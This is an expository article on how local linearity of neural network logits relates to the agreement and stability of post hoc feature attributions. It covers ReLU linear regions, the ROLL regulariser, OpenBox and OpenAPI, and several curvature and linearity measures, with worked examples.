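# Local linearity of neural network outputs and the consistency of post hoc explanations

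## Attribution explanations and what it means for them to be consistent

An attribution method explains one output of a trained model by giving each input feature a score, intended to measure how much that feature mattered to the output. The model is usually a neural network, which has far too many weights for anyone to work out its behaviour by reading them. The explanation is post hoc because engineers first train the network, generally for accuracy alone, and then apply the attribution method. Dozens of methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Their scores differ much less for a linear model, because a handful of coefficients describes it completely. This motivates the idea that explanations should be more consistent for an input if the network is nearly linear around it.

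### Logits, gradients and tangents

A small classifier for the Electricity dataset can illustrate the basic terms. The dataset covers the power market of New South Wales, Australia, from 1996 to 1998. In the benchmark version on OpenML (2022), a public dataset repository, each row describes half an hour with seven numbers: the date, the time of day, the price and demand in New South Wales, the price and demand in neighbouring Victoria, and the scheduled transfer of electricity between the two states. All seven are scaled from 0 to 1. The label, UP or DOWN, is the direction of the New South Wales price relative to its average over the last 24 hours. The seven numbers are the features, and one row of them is an input.

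A network for this task turns an input into two raw scores, called logits, one for UP and one for DOWN. A final softmax step exponentiates both logits and divides each exponential by the sum of the two, which yields two probabilities that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2.0 for UP and 0.5 for DOWN give UP a probability of about 82%.

Explanations usually target the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave one reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early and influential paper on explaining image classifiers. When they searched for images that a network would score highly for a given class, they maximised the raw class score, because a class's probability can also rise just because the scores of other classes fall. In the electricity example, if the UP logit stays at 2.0 and the DOWN logit drops to −0.5, the probability of UP rises to about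 92%.

Softmax also introduces nonlinearity. Even if both logits are exactly linear in the features, the probability $p$ of UP follows an S-shaped curve. Its sensitivity to any feature is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 where the classifier is undecided but under 0.05 where $p$ is 95%. A model can therefore be linear in its logits and strongly curved in its probabilities, so any statement about linearity has to specify the output it refers to.

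The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay put. Take an invented UP logit that depends on only two of the seven features, the New South Wales demand $d$ and the transfer $t$:

$$f(d,t) = 4d^2 - 3t$$

Its gradient is $(8d, -3)$. At the input $d = 0.5$, $t = 0.4$, the logit is −0.2 and the gradient is $(4, -3)$, so a small rise in demand raises the score for UP at a rate of 4, and a small rise in the transfer lowers it at a rate of 3.

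The value and the gradient at one input $x_0$ together define the first-order, or tangent, approximation:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)$$

This is the linear function plus a constant that matches the network's output at $x_0$ and its slope there in every direction. Its accuracy elsewhere depends on the distance from $x_0$. If demand rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the invented logit becomes 0.24 and the tangent gives 0.20, but at a demand of 0.9 the logit is 2.04 and the tangent gives 1.40. Every smooth function has a tangent approximation at every point, so having one is no evidence that a network is close to linear over any distance that matters.

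### What an attribution is

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey comparing the main families of methods, defines an attribution as a vector with one entry per feature that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction. For the electricity classifier, an attribution has seven numbers per input. Many methods also need a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as all zeros or the average row of the data.

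The survey distinguishes attribution from interpretability and causal effects. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can predict or audit a model's behaviour from its structure. A causal effect is the change that an outside intervention would produce. A high attribution score for demand describes how the classifier's logit depends on the demand column of the table, not how the price in New South Wales would have changed if demand had actually been higher.

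The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's class score is highly non-linear in the image, so they replaced it with its tangent approximation near the given image. The weights of this approximation are the gradient, and they used the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. They therefore explained the network by explaining a linear model that resembles it near one input.

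### Why a linear model is the reference case

A linear model has the form $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one coefficient per feature and $b$ is a constant. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gave three reasons for regarding such a model as interpretable. Its features correspond to measured quantities, like demand or the time of day. Each coefficient measures how much its feature adds to or subtracts from the output. The contributions also add up, so one can discuss the effect of demand without knowing the transfer.

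A linear model also has the same gradient, $w$, at every input, so an explanation computed at one row of the table holds for all the others. No curved function has this property. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this exact. If we know that a function is linear, its value and gradient at a single input $x_0$ determine the entire function, because the gradient is $w$ and subtracting $w\cdot x_0$ from the value gives $b$. For the electricity classifier, this takes eight numbers, whereas the same eight numbers from a curved network would determine only the tangent at that input.

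*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) calls linear models "the gold standard in model explainability". However, explanation methods can return different numbers even when the model is exactly linear. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that, of eight popular methods, some return the coefficients of such a model and others return each coefficient multiplied by the value of its feature. Both are legitimate descriptions of a linear model.

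### Agreement, stability and equally accurate models

An attribution depends on the model, the input and the method, as Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) observe in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. When two attributions differ, it matters which of these changed. People call explanations "inconsistent" in all three cases, even though the problems are quite different.

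**Agreement** concerns different methods applied to the same model and the same input. Two methods can rank the features of the invented logit differently even when both are calculated correctly. At $d = 0.5$, $t = 0.4$, the gradient gives demand a score of 4 and the transfer a score of −3, so demand ranks first by magnitude. Another simple method sets one feature at a time to a baseline of zero and records how much the logit falls. It gives demand a score of 1.0 and the transfer a score of −1.2, so the transfer ranks first.

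Practitioners care more about the order and signs of attribution scores than about their exact values. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and all but one said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. The data scientists saw disagreement when, for instance, one explanation of a loan decision ranked salary above credit score and another ranked them the other way around. One participant had seen a past bankruptcy contribute positively to a loan denial under one method and negatively under another.

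**Stability** concerns one method applied to the same model at nearby inputs. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) say that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations. They argue that an explanation of a point is of little use if it fails at nearby points, because people want to apply it to similar cases. In the invented logit, the gradient alone gives demand a score of 3.2 at a demand of 0.40, above the transfer's score of 3. At a demand of 0.35, the score of demand falls to 2.8 and the transfer becomes the top feature, although the two half-hours differ by only a twentieth of the demand scale.

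The gradient is correct at both inputs, because the logit is less sensitive to demand when demand is low. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the network may want to see every local quirk, whereas someone trying to learn about the electricity market will want only the dependencies that hold across similar inputs.

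Some methods sample random variations of the input, so two runs on the identical input can give different explanations until the number of samples is large enough. Müller and colleagues treat this as a matter of numerical stability. More computing time reduces this variation, which is separate from how explanations differ between neighbouring inputs, though the similar names can cause confusion.

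Explanations can also differ between equally accurate models, even when the input and the explanation method stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. According to the explanations, the main driver is prior convictions in the model built from decision trees and age in the logistic regression. The paper calls comparing methods on one model and comparing models under one method "orthogonal questions".

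The same thing can happen between networks of identical design. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs can end with the same accuracy but different internal dependencies. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models for one task. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where such models make different predictions from cases where they make the same prediction on different grounds. They call the latter decision-basis multiplicity and study it by comparing attributions across networks that put the same input in the same class.

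Linearity does not prevent it. Suppose the prices in New South Wales and Victoria were always equal in the data. A linear model with a coefficient of 2 on the first price and 0 on the second would then make the same predictions as a model with those coefficients swapped. Each model's gradient is constant across inputs, yet their explanations attribute the predictions to different states' prices. Linearity might therefore make explanations consistent only in the sense of agreement and stability, and "consistency" is best kept as the umbrella term for those two.

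### The hypothesis and its two parts

Schwarzschild and colleagues state the hypothesis as "Linearity implies more explainer consistency." Linearity here is local, meaning how closely some linear function plus a constant matches the network over a neighbourhood of an input. The neighbourhood must be specified because its size can change the result. The invented logit is close to linear if demand may vary by 0.1, but clearly curved if it may vary by 0.4.

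The agreement claim is that, for a given input, different methods give more similar attributions the closer the network is to linear over the neighbourhoods those methods use. Han and colleagues showed that the eight methods they studied all fit a linear model to the network around the input, but differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit. The gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood, while methods with a baseline use points that may lie far away. On a curved function, different neighbourhoods lead to different best-fitting lines, but if the network were linear across all of them, every method would fit the same line. In the running example, suppose we replace the curved logit with its tangent at $d = 0.5$, $t = 0.4$. Setting features to zero then gives scores of 2.0 for demand and −1.2 for the transfer, so demand leads under both this method and the gradient.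 The scores still differ from the gradient's 4 and −3, because the gradient reports the coefficients and setting features to zero multiplies them by the feature values.

The stability claim has a more direct basis. If a network has low curvature, its gradient hardly changes as the input moves, so an attribution built from gradients should hardly change either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed their self-explaining networks around this idea. The coefficients in such a network may depend on the input, but training pushes them to vary slowly, so that around each input the network behaves like a linear model with stable coefficients. For ordinary networks, the claim is that a given method produces more similar attributions at nearby inputs when the network is closer to linear over the region containing them.

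Agreement between methods and stability across inputs can each occur without the other. Between a demand of 0.50 and one of 0.51, the gradient of the invented logit is very stable, moving only from 4.00 to 4.08, yet the zero-baseline method ranks the features in the opposite order from the gradient at both inputs. Conversely, two methods that both use only a tiny neighbourhood of the input can agree at every input while their shared attribution changes sharply from one input to the next. Researchers therefore test the two claims separately. A test of agreement computes several methods' attributions at the same inputs, for networks that differ in how linear they are, and compares the methods. A test of stability applies a single method, shifts the input slightly, and checks whether the attribution moves less in networks with lower curvature.

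## Why many networks are exactly linear on small regions, and how small the regions are

The logits of many neural networks consist of linear pieces that meet at creases. Around almost every input, such a network exactly equals its tangent over a small neighbourhood, whereas a curved function generally equals its tangent only at a single point. The gradient is constant in that neighbourhood, so as an explanation it is perfectly stable there. How much this helps in practice depends on the size of the pieces and on how much the gradient changes from one piece to the next.

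### ReLU and activation patterns

Each hidden neuron of a network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. An activation function then transforms the result, $z$. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active at an input if $z$, the value to which it applies ReLU, is positive there. The activation pattern of an input is the set of hidden neurons that are active at that input.

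Once we fix the pattern, each ReLU merely multiplies its $z$ by 1 or by 0. What remains is a chain of weighted sums, which is a linear function plus a constant. For a network with two hidden layers, whose three weight matrices are $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$, the gradients of the logits are the rows of

$$W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The input affects this product only through the pattern, so all inputs with the same pattern have the same gradient.

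A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

At the input (1, 0.5), the first neuron has $z = 1.5$ and the second has $z = -0.5$. Only the first is active, so the output is 1.5 and the gradient is (2, 1). The two lines on which one of the neurons has $z = 0$ divide the plane into four regions:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Function on the region | Gradient |
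|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | (2, 1) |
| active | active | $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$ | (1, 2) |
| inactive | active | $x_2 - x_1$ | (−1, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | (0, 0) |

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves layer by layer that these regions are convex polyhedra, in any number of dimensions. For a neuron in the first layer, the condition $z > 0$ holds on one side of a flat boundary. Among inputs that share a first-layer pattern, the second-layer values of $z$ are also linear in the input, so each second-layer neuron adds another flat boundary. The same argument applies to each later layer, and the inputs that satisfy all the conditions form a polyhedron. Because the polyhedron is convex, if two inputs have the same pattern, so does every point on the straight line between them. Checking the two ends is therefore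 enough to show that the network is linear along the whole line.

The same reasoning applies to most components of standard image classifiers. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a method for listing a network's regions, covers convolutions, pooling, batch normalisation and the residual connections that add a layer's input to its output. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using statistics that are fixed after training, so it too is a linear function plus a constant. Smooth activation functions, which are common in language models, generally leave no exactly linear regions.

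### The distance to the nearest boundary

How far can an input move, in any direction, before the pattern changes? Within the region around $x_0$, the value $z_j$ of hidden neuron $j$ is linear in the input:

$$z_j(x) = z_j(x_0) + \nabla z_j(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)$$

Per unit of distance, $z_j$ changes by at most the length of its gradient, $\|\nabla z_j(x_0)\|$. Bringing it to zero therefore takes a step of at least $|z_j(x_0)| / \|\nabla z_j(x_0)\|$, and a step straight along the gradient achieves this minimum. The radius of the largest ball around $x_0$ that fits inside the region is the smallest of these distances over all hidden neurons:

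$$r(x_0) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x_0)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x_0)\|}$$

At (1, 0.5) in the example network, the first neuron's gradient is (2, 1), with length $\sqrt{5}$, and its boundary is $1.5/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.671$ away. The second neuron's gradient is (−1, 1), with length $\sqrt{2}$, and its boundary is $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$ away. The radius is the smaller distance, 0.354, and the nearest boundary point is (0.75, 0.75).

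In deeper networks, a neuron's gradient is valid only until some earlier neuron switches. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, derive the same formula and note that the distance for a single neuron is accurate only if the nearest point on its boundary lies inside the current region. The minimum distance over all neurons is still accurate, because no neuron switches before the input reaches the closest boundary. However, it can understate how far the network stays linear. If a neuron has no influence on the output at that input, for instance because the later neurons it feeds are inactive, its boundary separates two activation patterns that compute the same function.

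The formula needs the gradient of every hidden neuron, not just those of the logits. To compute them, Lee and colleagues freeze the activation pattern, which makes the network linear. They then feed it an all-zero input and, for each feature, an input with a 1 in that feature and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the all-zero result from each of the other results gives all the gradients. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, a training step that needed all these gradients ran about 12 times faster this way than with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients.

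### How small the regions are, and an attempt to enlarge them

Lee and colleagues applied the formula to a four-layer ReLU network for MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each of the 10,000 test images fell into a different linear region with its own gradient. Across the test images, the median radius was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091.

They also measured how far a single pixel can change before some neuron switches. For the median image, the most sensitive pixel could change by only 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. In a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels, the regions were even smaller, with a median radius of 0.00006. Exact linearity over such short distances is little help in applying an explanation to a similar case.

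Lee and colleagues therefore trained networks to have larger regions. Maximising the radius directly makes training difficult, because only the closest neuron counts and its gradient appears in a denominator. Their regulariser, called ROLL for "robust local linearity", replaces the fraction with a sum. In the form they used for MNIST, it adds to the training loss a multiple of the average, over all hidden neurons, of

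$$\|\nabla z_j\|^2 + C\max(0,\, 1 - |z_j|)$$

The first term makes each neuron less sensitive to the input. The second pushes the neuron's $z$ away from zero until $|z|$ is at least 1, and the constant $C$ sets the weight of this term. Both terms increase the distance to the neuron's boundary.

| Training on MNIST | Accuracy | Regions containing the 10,000 test images | Median radius | Largest radius |
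|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| ROLL, $C = 0.25$ | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.1070 |
| ROLL, $C = 1$ | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 |

ROLL made the regions roughly ten times larger at equal accuracy, but almost every test image was still the only one in its region. With accuracy a percentage point lower, the regions were larger still, but some contained different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7. In the speaker network, ROLL made the margins about four times larger at equal accuracy, although Lee and colleagues had tuned its settings for that experiment on the test data.

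Their largest experiment used an 18-layer residual network, or ResNet, on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories. Each image has about 270,000 pixel values, so computing the radius would have taken too much computation. They instead changed every pixel at random by up to 8/256 and measured the gradient distortion, the sum of the absolute changes in the gradient of the correct class's logit. The median distortion fell only about 6% with ROLL, from 777 to 732. They also searched for the worst change within the same limits, and the median of these worst cases fell from 1,118 to 1,047. For the most extreme images, the distortion fell by nearly 30%. Both networks had about the same accuracy.

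Even the modest median improvement is hard to interpret, because the distortion is an absolute number and ROLL penalises large gradients inside the network. If ROLL had only made all the logit gradients 6% smaller, the distortion would have fallen by the same 6%, but explanations would be no steadier. A more informative result is that, of 1,024 test images altered to distort the gradient as much as possible, only 42 changed class in the ordinary network and 40 in the ROLL network. So a network's predictions can stay the same while its gradients change substantially.

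### Why region size does not determine how steady the gradient is

Scale explains part of the gap between the two results. A random change of up to 8/256 in each of 270,000 pixel values moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 9. The radii of the Caltech-256 network are unknown, but even 0.43, the largest radius that ROLL achieved for any MNIST image, would be only about 5% of this distance. Beyond the radius, the consistency of explanations depends on how much the gradient changes across all the boundaries crossed.

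Larger regions do not necessarily reduce that total. For example, a ReLU network can approximate the demand term of the invented electricity logit, $4d^2$, by joining points on the curve with straight lines. With 10 equal pieces between $d = 0$ and $d = 1$, the slope rises from 0.4 to 7.6 in jumps of 0.8. With 1,000 pieces, it rises from 0.004 to 7.996 in jumps of 0.008. The first network's regions are a hundred times wider, but over a neighbourhood that spans several of them, the slope changes by about the same amount in both networks. The wider regions reduce the change only for an input whose neighbourhood fits inside one of them.

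For the same reason, tiny regions do not show that a network is far from linear. If we replace the term with $4d + 0.04d^2$ and again use 1,000 pieces, the slope rises only from 4.00 to 4.08 across the range, although the regions are just as small. The MNIST radii show how far exact linearity extends, but a network can remain approximately linear much further. Testing this requires measures that span many boundaries, because the Hessian, the usual measure of curvature, is zero inside every region of a ReLU network and undefined on the boundaries.

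Some evidence suggests that neighbouring regions have less similar linear maps when a network has more inputs. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes an experiment on 140 small networks, each with three hidden layers of 7 to 50 neurons, that classified MNIST images compressed to between 2 and 20 numbers. The researchers merged regions that had nearly the same linear map from the input to the last hidden layer. With two or three inputs, many regions merged at a tolerance of 10%. With 15 or 20 inputs, few merged until the tolerance reached 20% to 30%. In the networks with 50 neurons per layer and at least ten inputs, nearly every region remained distinct even at 50%.

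This suggests that wider networks do compute different functions on different regions, but the test was stricter than a comparison of explanations would be. Two regions could merge only if exactly the same neurons were active in the last hidden layer. If they differed in a single neuron with little weight on the output, they counted as distinct, even though the gradients of their logits might be almost identical.

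### How many regions trained networks have, and where they lie

Researchers first counted regions to study how complicated a function a network can represent. Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the number of regions a network can have grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks have only a small fraction of that number. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Hanin and Rolnick, who found that the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

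Qi and colleagues counted every linear region inside a square for networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Before training, there were about 1,150. They trained the networks on random points with random labels, which a network can only memorise. With 200 points, the count rose to about 2,400 by the end of training. With 10,000 points, it fell to about 40, and the networks failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. A low region count can therefore result from failed training rather than from a simple and accurate model.

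The number and size of the regions also depend on the training objective. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) examined flat slices through the input space, each passing through three MNIST images. A classifier trained on labels had about 12,800 regions in such a slice. SimSiam, a method that trains without labels by matching altered versions of the same image, produced about 3,650 regions, and their average area was more than three times as large. It was also less accurate, at 79% against 88%.

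*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, by Gaines and Bi (2026), proves that a region has on average at most $2d$ neighbours, where $d$ is the number of input features. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, this bound on the average is 1,568. The regions that contain real data matter most for explanations, and in the paper's experiments these had more neighbours on average, and so more boundaries around them, than empty regions.

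Training also moves the boundaries of the linear regions. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites earlier work in which, late in training, regions migrated away from the data towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In its own experiment, training changed the number of times neurons switched along straight lines between data points, and the change was very different for pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes. A typical radius for a whole dataset may therefore be a poor guide to inputs near the decision boundary, where people may especially want an explanation.

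Wei, Qi and Shen designed a regulariser that does the opposite of ROLL. Early in training, it pushes each neuron's $z$ towards zero at the data points, which brings the boundaries closer and creates more regions. On toy data, the number of regions rose and performance improved. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, final accuracy was about the same or slightly better, but they did not count the regions there. Together with the ROLL results, this suggests that developers can, to some extent, change the size of the regions around their data without losing accuracy.

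### Explanations that are exact within a region

A ReLU network is exactly linear on each region, so the coefficients of a region's linear function can explain the network's predictions there. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method called OpenBox that does this. OpenBox records an input's activation pattern, multiplies out the weight matrices, and reports the resulting coefficients for each class, so every input in a region receives the same explanation. It can also list all the linear functions that a network applies to a dataset. One small network with 22 hidden neurons had about 4.2 million conceivable activation patterns, but only 266 of them occurred.

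The coefficients are the gradients of the logits, so "exact" here means only that the explanation has no approximation error inside the region. Chu and colleagues tested this on images of clothing by comparing each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour in the dataset. The two were identical for only about half of the images, because the other neighbours often lay in different regions. These networks had ten hidden neurons and at most 78 regions in use. In the ordinary MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, no two of the 10,000 test images shared a region, so exactness would not have guaranteed the same explanation for any pair.

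OpenBox requires access to the weights. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAPI for models that outsiders can only query, such as those behind a cloud service. OpenAPI uses the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits and is therefore linear within a region. With $d$ features, this linear function has $d + 1$ unknowns, one coefficient per feature and a constant. OpenAPI queries the model at the input and at $d + 1$ random points in a cube around it, which gives $d + 2$ equations, one more than needed to solve for the unknowns.

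If a single linear function satisfies all the equations, it is the correct one with probability 1. If none does, the cube extends beyond the region, and OpenAPI halves its width and tries again. For ReLU networks on MNIST and on images of clothing, this took between 10 and 11 rounds on average, and by then the cube was close to a thousandth of its original width.

OpenAPI halves its cube repeatedly because no fixed distance suits every input. An input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, so the cube may have to be arbitrarily small. Cong and colleagues also estimated gradients by moving one pixel at a time by 0.0001. Even these steps left the input's linear region for about 1% of the MNIST images. With much smaller steps, the probabilities barely changed and rounding errors spoiled the estimates.

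The explanation changes abruptly at a boundary. When a neuron switches on, the logit's gradient changes by that neuron's gradient multiplied by its influence on the logit. In the two-neuron example, crossing the line $x_1 = x_2$ from the region containing (1, 0.5) adds (−1, 1) to the gradient, changing it from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The gradient is undefined on the line itself, so software has to use one of the slopes that meet there.

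The output has no such jump. The network outputs 1.26 at both (0.76, 0.74) and (0.74, 0.76). These inputs are less than 0.03 apart, but the first feature has the larger coefficient at one and the second feature does at the other. Each explanation is exact in its own region.

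## Measuring how close to linear a network is over a neighbourhood

Exact linearity ends at the first boundary, so measuring linearity over a useful distance means comparing the network with some linear function and reporting the mismatch. Researchers do this in several ways, which can rank the same two networks differently. A function of one variable is enough to show most of the differences:

$$f(x) = x + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

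At $x = 0$ its value is 0 and its slope is 1, so its tangent there is the line $y = x$.

### The tangent gap

The most direct measure is the error of the tangent approximation after a step $d$:

$$\text{gap}(d) = |f(x+d) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot d|$$

In the example, a step of $d$ from 0 gives a gap of $d^2/2$, which is 0.005 for a step of 0.1 and 0.5 for a step of 1. With many features, the gap also depends on the direction of the step. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) therefore defined the local linearity measure as the largest gap over all steps up to a given size.

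They studied adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its loss. They measured the gap on this loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, rather than on a logit. Their networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, and every value could change by up to 8/255. The largest gap was around 10 when the training images were altered using only one or two gradient steps, and around 0.1 with four or more.

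Nobody can check every point of a neighbourhood in 3,072 dimensions, so Qin and colleagues searched for the largest gap with 50 gradient steps. The true maximum may be higher than the one they found, especially if the surface is too jagged for gradients to direct the search well. The maximum also describes only the worst step, so the network may be almost linear in nearly every other direction.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, a 2024 paper on image classifiers, uses a variant by Rocamora and colleagues that does not require gradients. This variant picks two random points near the input and a random point on the line between them. It then averages the squared difference between the loss at the point between them and the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. For a linear function, this difference is always zero.

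### The Hessian norm

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the $i$-th entry of the gradient changes with feature $j$. Either of two norms can summarise it in one number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest change in the gradient per unit of distance, over all directions, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

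For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries. Multiplying it by a vector $z$ is much cheaper, because the product is approximately a difference between two gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla f(x + hz) - \nabla f(x)}{h}$$

If the entries of $z$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the average of $z_j z_k$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The cross terms then vanish on average:

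$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 = \sum_{i,j,k} H_{ij}H_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k] = \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2 = \|H\|_F^2$$

A few random vectors therefore give an estimate of the squared Frobenius norm. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) derives this identity for the loss, and *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) uses the same estimate for the logit of the predicted class.

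The estimate is noisy when curvature is concentrated in a few directions, as it was in the image classifiers Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied. If only one direction is curved, slightly more than half of single draws give less than half the true value. The average of $z\cdot Hz$ looks similar but estimates the trace of the Hessian, which is unsuitable for measuring linearity because upward and downward curvature can cancel. For example, the function $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is curved but has a trace of zero.

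### The error of the best linear fit

The tangent takes its slope from a single point. One can instead evaluate the output at many points in the neighbourhood and fit a linear function to the results by least squares. The measure of fit can be the mean absolute error or $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the fit reproduces.

For $x$ between −1 and 1, the line that best fits $f$ is $x + 1/6$. Its mean absolute error is 0.128 and its $R^2$ is 0.94, although the slope of $f$ rises from 0 to 2 across the interval. A line can therefore fit the output well even when the gradient changes a lot.

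Small ripples can make these measures disagree sharply. The function $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.001 of the line $y = x$, but its slope swings between 0 and 2. At $x = 0$ the slope is 2, so the tangent gap after a step of 1 is about 1. The second derivative is 0 at that point, although its magnitude reaches 1,000 nearby. The function is therefore almost perfectly linear by the best fit, far from linear by the tangent gap, and exactly linear by the Hessian at the input. An explanation method that fits a line across the interval would report a coefficient of about 1, while the gradient at $x = 0$ is 2.

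With many features, a linear fit needs many points. Schwarzschild and colleagues reduced the problem to two dimensions. They picked three random inputs $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ from the test set, which define a plane:

$$p_1 + a(p_2 - p_1) + b(p_3 - p_1)$$

They computed the logit of the first class at points across this plane, fitted a linear regression to it, and recorded the mean absolute error. They repeated this for ten random planes. If the logit is linear in all the features, it is also linear in $a$ and $b$, so the error is zero on every plane.

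The converse is weaker because each plane covers only two directions. For the electricity classifier, a plane might also pass through a winter night, a summer afternoon and a spring morning. This tests linearity over the distance between unrelated half-hours, whereas an explanation concerns one half-hour and the inputs close to it. A network could have a large error on such planes and still be close to linear around each input.

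### Why the scale of the output matters

Dividing $f$ by ten leaves its shape the same, but some of the measures change:

| Measure | $f$ | $f/10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tangent gap for steps up to 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Second derivative at 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute error of the best line on [−1, 1] | 0.128 | 0.0128 |
| Normalised curvature at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $R^2$ of the best line on [−1, 1] | 0.94 | 0.94 |

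Normalised curvature comes from Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. It is the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient:

$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Rescaling the output multiplies both norms by the same factor, which cancels except for the effect of $\varepsilon$.

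The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between real networks. Srinivas and colleagues trained one image classifier with a penalty on large gradients and another with a design meant to lower its curvature. The classifier with the gradient penalty had the smaller Hessian norm, 777 against 1,144, but the larger normalised curvature, 89 against 70. Much of the difference in Hessian norm came from its smaller gradients.

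The same problem affects the planes of Schwarzschild and colleagues, because their error is in units of the logit. They compared networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights and can therefore shrink the logits. A lower error on the planes could come from straighter logits, smaller logits or both, and reporting $R^2$ as well would help to distinguish these. The measure of Rocamora and colleagues is squared, so a change in scale changes it by the square of that factor. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, networks trained to resist altered images had errors about a hundred times smaller than an ordinary network's, but a tenfold reduction in the variation of the loss would produce the same difference on its own.

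Normalised curvature also limits the tangent gap. By Taylor's theorem, the gap is at most half the largest Hessian norm along the step, multiplied by $\|d\|^2$. If $C$ is at most $C_{\max}$ in the neighbourhood, Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient norm can grow by a factor of at most $e^{C_{\max}\|d\|}$ over the step. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{\text{gap}(d)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{\max}\,\|d\|^2\, e^{C_{\max}\|d\|}$$

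Their main text gives this limit with $\|d\|$ in place of $\|d\|^2$ and without the exponential factor, but that version is not true in general. For example, the function $e^x$ has a normalised curvature of 1 everywhere. At $x = 0$, a step of 1 gives a gap of 0.72, above the printed limit of 0.5 but below the full limit of 1.36.

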